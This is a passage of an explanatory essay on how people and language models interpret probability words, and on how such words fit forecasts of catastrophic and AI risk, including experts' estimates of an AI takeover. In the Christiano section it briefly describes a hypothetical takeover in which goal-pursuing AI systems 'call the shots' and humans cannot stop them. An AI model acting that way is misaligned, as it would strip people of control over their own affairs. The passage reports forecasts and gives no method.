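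Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, whereas "a 20% chance" of a large gain might be a reason to buy. In the second experiment, participants found that words conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that numbers conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation. According to one sentence in the results, low numerical forecasts gave the clearer recommendation, but this contradicts the article's discussion and is probably a slip. Once Collins and Mandel controlled for whether the implied advice had worked out, the numerical accuracy of the forecast hardly affected the adviser's credibility.

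They recommend that experts use numbers for forecasts and arguments for advice. The risk of mixing the two is a better reason for dropping the word than any in the overlap scores, because a reader can take the right range from "unlikely (20–45%)" and still read it as advice not to bother. Numbers are not perfectly neutral either. Teigen reports that when people complete a sentence like "the team has a 30% chance of success, because …", they give reasons for success about as often as reasons for failure.

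### Do language models read the words as people do?

Language models largely attach the same numbers to probability words as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 11 expressions to 19 models, from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times what number each expression stood for, and compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's older synthesis of 20 studies of human readers. The models put the words in the same order as people do and gave almost exactly the human values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Most of their other values were somewhat higher than the human ones. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51%, compared with 37% for people. Human readers disagree with one another about this word, with some putting it near zero and others near 50%.

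If a model's "unlikely" stands for a higher number than a person's, someone told that side effects are unlikely will take the risk to be lower than the model's estimate. But part of the gap may come from the human figures. The average readings of "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85 in the older synthesis and about 96 in the models' answers. The context-free readings in Wintle's study add up to 97. On this measure, the models are closer to Wintle's participants than the older human benchmark is, and Petridis and colleagues accept that human usage may have changed since the older studies.

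They also tested each model's consistency by asking it for a word to describe a given percentage and later for the percentage that word represented. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original percentage on average. Four of the smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50% every time. All these tests used words without context. Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Belem and colleagues that models assign a higher number to a word when they believe the statement it is attached to, and that this bias is much larger in models than in people.

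Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that models and people differ greatly. In their table for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, "very likely" is 36%, against 85% for people, and "likely" is 0%, against about 66%.

These values measure how accurate GPT-4o was when it used each word, not what it understood the word to mean. Duan and colleagues had it answer science questions while expressing its uncertainty in words, and then fitted a number to each word so that the numbers best predicted which answers were correct. A low value for "likely" means that GPT-4o tended to be wrong when it used the word. An overconfident doctor might know that "likely" means about 70% and still be right only 40% of the time when using it. Both results can therefore be true, because a model can know what people mean by "very likely" and still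 misuse it when describing its own answers.

The individual values are also unreliable. Duan and colleagues fitted them to a few hundred questions per dataset, and some of the words may have occurred only rarely. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received the same value, 0.355, which would be unlikely if the method had measured each phrase separately.

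## What does this mean for forecasts of catastrophic and AI risk?

The 2019 experiment used sentences from intelligence reports and did not test forecasts about global catastrophe or AI. Wintle and colleagues' only relevant comment is a brief remark that reserving some words for very narrow ranges, perhaps even 0–1%, matters most in fields that routinely predict rare or almost certain events. Any other implications for catastrophic and AI risk forecasts have to be inferred from other evidence.

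### Where the words run out

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast long-term dangers to humanity and tried to persuade one another. They included superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and specialists in fields such as AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) distrust such forecasts but consider this the best exercise of its kind. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

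ICD 203's lowest range starts at 1%, so it has no term for a 0.38% chance. Its term for 3% is "almost no chance", and an analyst who stretched that term to cover 0.38% as well would hide an eightfold difference. With about eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction corresponds to an expected 240 million deaths, and a 0.38% chance to about 30 million. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers 0.38%, but it also covers one in a million. "Almost no chance" also sounds like advice to ignore the risk, which neither group of forecasters necessarily intended.

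More recent forecasts have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a less extreme outcome than extinction, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances up to 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
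|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In ICD 203's terms, the two forecasts for 2100 are "almost no chance" and "very unlikely". Few readers would guess from those words that the second forecast is five times the first.

Probability words work better for a smaller disaster from the same survey, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. In words, these are "likely", "likely" and "unlikely", which preserves the main disagreement.

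A new word for 0–1% would fill the gap at the bottom of the scale, but risks below 1% can differ by factors of thousands. Giving each tenfold step its own word would soon take more than the seven or so words that people can tell apart. European medicine labels already use "rare" and "very rare" only for tiny risks, but in the studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, lay readers took "rare" to mean about 10%.

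Surgery has a similar problem. In one survey from the same review, researchers asked 290 patients and 57 clinicians what various phrases meant when applied to a major complication. The median answer for "low risk" was 10% among patients and 1% among clinicians. For "negligible risk" the medians were 5% and 0%. A patient who hears "low risk" from a surgeon may therefore assume a risk ten times higher than the surgeon means.

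### How much accuracy do words cost?

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured the effect of rounding forecasts to the nearest official probability word. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The volunteers had answered in percentages, and the researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the range it fell in. Under ICD 203, for example, a forecast of 60% became 67.5%, the middle of "likely".

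They compared the two sets of forecasts by their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

Rounding to the ICD 203 ranges made scores 0.7% worse on average. Superforecasters' scores worsened by 6.1% on average but by a median of only 1.7%, so a minority of questions account for much of the average. Rounding to a coarser scale of three levels, such as "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, made forecasters' scores 11.8% worse on average.

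Friedman and colleagues used seven equal bands in place of the ICD 203 ranges and found mixed results at the ends of the scale. Rounding forecasts below about 14% reduced accuracy by 3.4% on average but slightly improved it on the median question. It made superforecasters' scores in that band 86% worse on average. Distinguishing 2% from 7% apparently helped the best forecasters a lot but made little difference for many ordinary forecasters.

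The average loss of 0.7% is weak evidence that the official words are good enough for forecasts of catastrophe, because the study's forecasts extended only 76 days ahead on average and the Brier score barely changes between very small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.38% and an analyst rounds it to 3%. The expected score worsens by (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, compared with an average score of 0.153 in the study. Yet a government that set its spending on prevention by multiplying the probability by the harm would spend about eight times as much as it should.

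People also often round their own forecasts. About three quarters of the volunteers' forecasts were multiples of 5%, and nearly a fifth were exactly 0% or 100%. People may therefore fail to distinguish small risks even when a percentage scale lets them.

### The same people, a different question

Numbers can be unreliable in a way that putting them in brackets after probability words would not fix. *Forecasting Existential Risks* describes how the tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, using two ways of asking about extinction. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

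In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance of a coin landing tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become US president. They then filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for human extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

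Most of these people probably had no figure in mind and gave one that suited the scale. The follow-up both added the examples and replaced percentages with odds, so it can't show which change mattered more. The scale can similarly affect the numbers people assign to words. In a 2009 survey by Graham and colleagues, 262 women attending follow-up visits for breast cancer had to choose from odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. For "rare", 58% chose 1 in 10,000, a thousandth of the 10% average in the pooled studies. About half chose the same odds for "very rare", since the scale went no lower. Andreadis and colleagues left this survey out of their averages for that reason.

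A headline such as "the public puts the risk of extinction at 5%" is therefore nearly meaningless without the wording of the question. Experts who have thought about the subject for years are probably less swayed by wording, but the follow-up covered only the public. Asking forecasters for both a percentage and odds would at least identify those whose two answers disagree.

Readers can also understand a number and still disagree about whether it is large. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered her 15% estimate of the chance of AI doom as a sign of techno-optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this bewildered experts, and that they themselves would call an estimate techno-optimistic only if it were about a thousand times smaller. Everyone in this case knew what 15% meant but disagreed about how much danger a techno-optimist can accept, and a range in brackets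 could not have settled that.

### From "high risk" to 10%

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a forecast in words in November 2026 and put numbers on it within days. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him opening his lectures in Toronto with a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

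A listener who is told there is a "high risk" of an event by some deadline still doesn't know its probability. "High risk" is not an ICD 203 term, and it mixes how probable an event is with how bad it would be. Someone could reasonably use it for a 10% or an 80% chance of losing control of the world.

The wording also changed in the reporting. In his opening remarks, Christiano called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards. The subtitle of Wells's article is "AI will probably kill most of us", which turns "many" into "most" and drops the condition that a takeover happens first. This is a much stronger claim than the one in Christiano's opening remarks, though he spoke on three nights and may have said something stronger later.

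Christiano later gave numbers in an interview. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports his one-year estimate. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his three-year estimate, which assumes AI companies fail to take proactive steps. In ICD 203's vocabulary, the three-year forecast is a "roughly even chance" and the one-year forecast is "very unlikely", a phrase that would have made a serious warning sound reassuring.

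The opening sentence of the lectures didn't mention the condition on the three-year figure, so a listener could not tell whether "high risk" assumed that companies would act. Treating 50% as the unstated meaning of "high risk" would be a mistake.

In the introduction to *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano also sees a 1-in-3 chance, if nothing slows the current trajectory, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is an estimate of AI's capability, while the 10% is the chance of an actual takeover. Someone who confused the two would make the takeover forecast more than three times too high. But if both estimates rest on the same assumptions, a reader can divide the second by the first and infer roughly a 30% chance that such a system, once built, would take over within the year, a calculation that would be impossible if the forecasts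 only said "high risk".

### Do the estimates have any basis?

None of Christiano's figures shows how much evidence supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is too little evidence to justify any figure for extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to AI extinction has happened. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts because the physics is well understood, whereas there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. The middle half of the estimates from the tournament's AI experts ran from 0.25% to 12%.

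Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record doesn't show whose forecasts of very rare events to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, yet it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of detecting this with the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, it would take about a hundred million.

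These huge numbers arise partly because the thought experiment includes events of every probability, and only one in a hundred is rare enough to matter. Testing skill at small probabilities is feasible: by a rough calculation, about a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score if both forecasters answered the same ones and every event had a true chance below 1%. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that skill at forecasting ordinary rare events may not carry over to forecasting extinction caused by AI.

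The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and experts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that they did about equally well. Their short-term records therefore give little reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers, although they accept forecasts of more measurable things, such as AI's economic effects. They would prefer experts to state their fears in plain words instead of turning vague intuitions into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague intuitions.

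But "a serious risk" is based on the same guess as "3%", and it hides how far experts disagree. Two people could sign the same statement about "serious risk" when one means 0.25% and the other 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor can cite that 48-fold spread, which is among their best evidence, only because the tournament required numbers.

Their objection is stronger when it concerns how officials use a number. An official can multiply a baseless 1% by billions of lives in a cost-benefit calculation and get an apparently rigorous case for drastic measures, which is much harder to do with a phrase.

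Giving a number makes an estimate clearer to readers, but not more accurate. Friedman and colleagues recount an example from before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", whereas Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable. The 30% may have been a poor estimate, but if the report had included it, Kennedy would have known that his advisers expected the plan to fail and could have asked them why.

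### Reporting the ignorance separately

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to report how much they don't know along with their estimates. He illustrates this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) with a six-sided die that has three sides hidden. Of the visible sides, one has a star and two are blank. At least one side has a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" of rolling one is 4/6. The gap between the two is ignorance. Based only on the visible sides, the probability of a star is 1/3.

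For AI risk, Lohn would replace the single probability with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn calculates probability as C / (C + N). Two very different states of mind can then produce the same 25%:

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
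| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 0.25 / 1 = 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.001 / 0.004 = 25% |

Two experts could both put the chance of a catastrophe at 25%, even if the first claims to know everything relevant and the second has almost no evidence, with the little there is pointing three to one against a catastrophe. A policymaker might reasonably pay for prevention in the first case and research in the second, but could not tell from "25%" alone which case they were in.

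The difference also matters when an analyst combines forecasts. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%, because both have some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain that no catastrophe will happen, their combined belief in a catastrophe is only 3% or 4%, depending on how the analyst handles the conflict between them.

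But Lohn's formula for probability is unreliable when ignorance is high, because the result then depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers that nobody can estimate well. If an expert has slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], the formula gives a probability of 100%. The 25% in the second row of the table would double to 50% if N fell from 0.003 to 0.001. Lohn acknowledges that the different ways of combining experts' judgments can give strange and conflicting results, and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

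Lohn's practical recommendation, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. American intelligence analysts already do something similar when they state their confidence separately from the likelihood.

Lohn sees the familiarity of the words "belief" and "plausibility" as an advantage, but doesn't test how readers understand them. "Likely" is also a familiar word, and people interpret it in very different ways. Someone who hears that an AI catastrophe is "99.7% plausible" could easily conclude that it is almost certain, when the expert meant that hardly anything is known.
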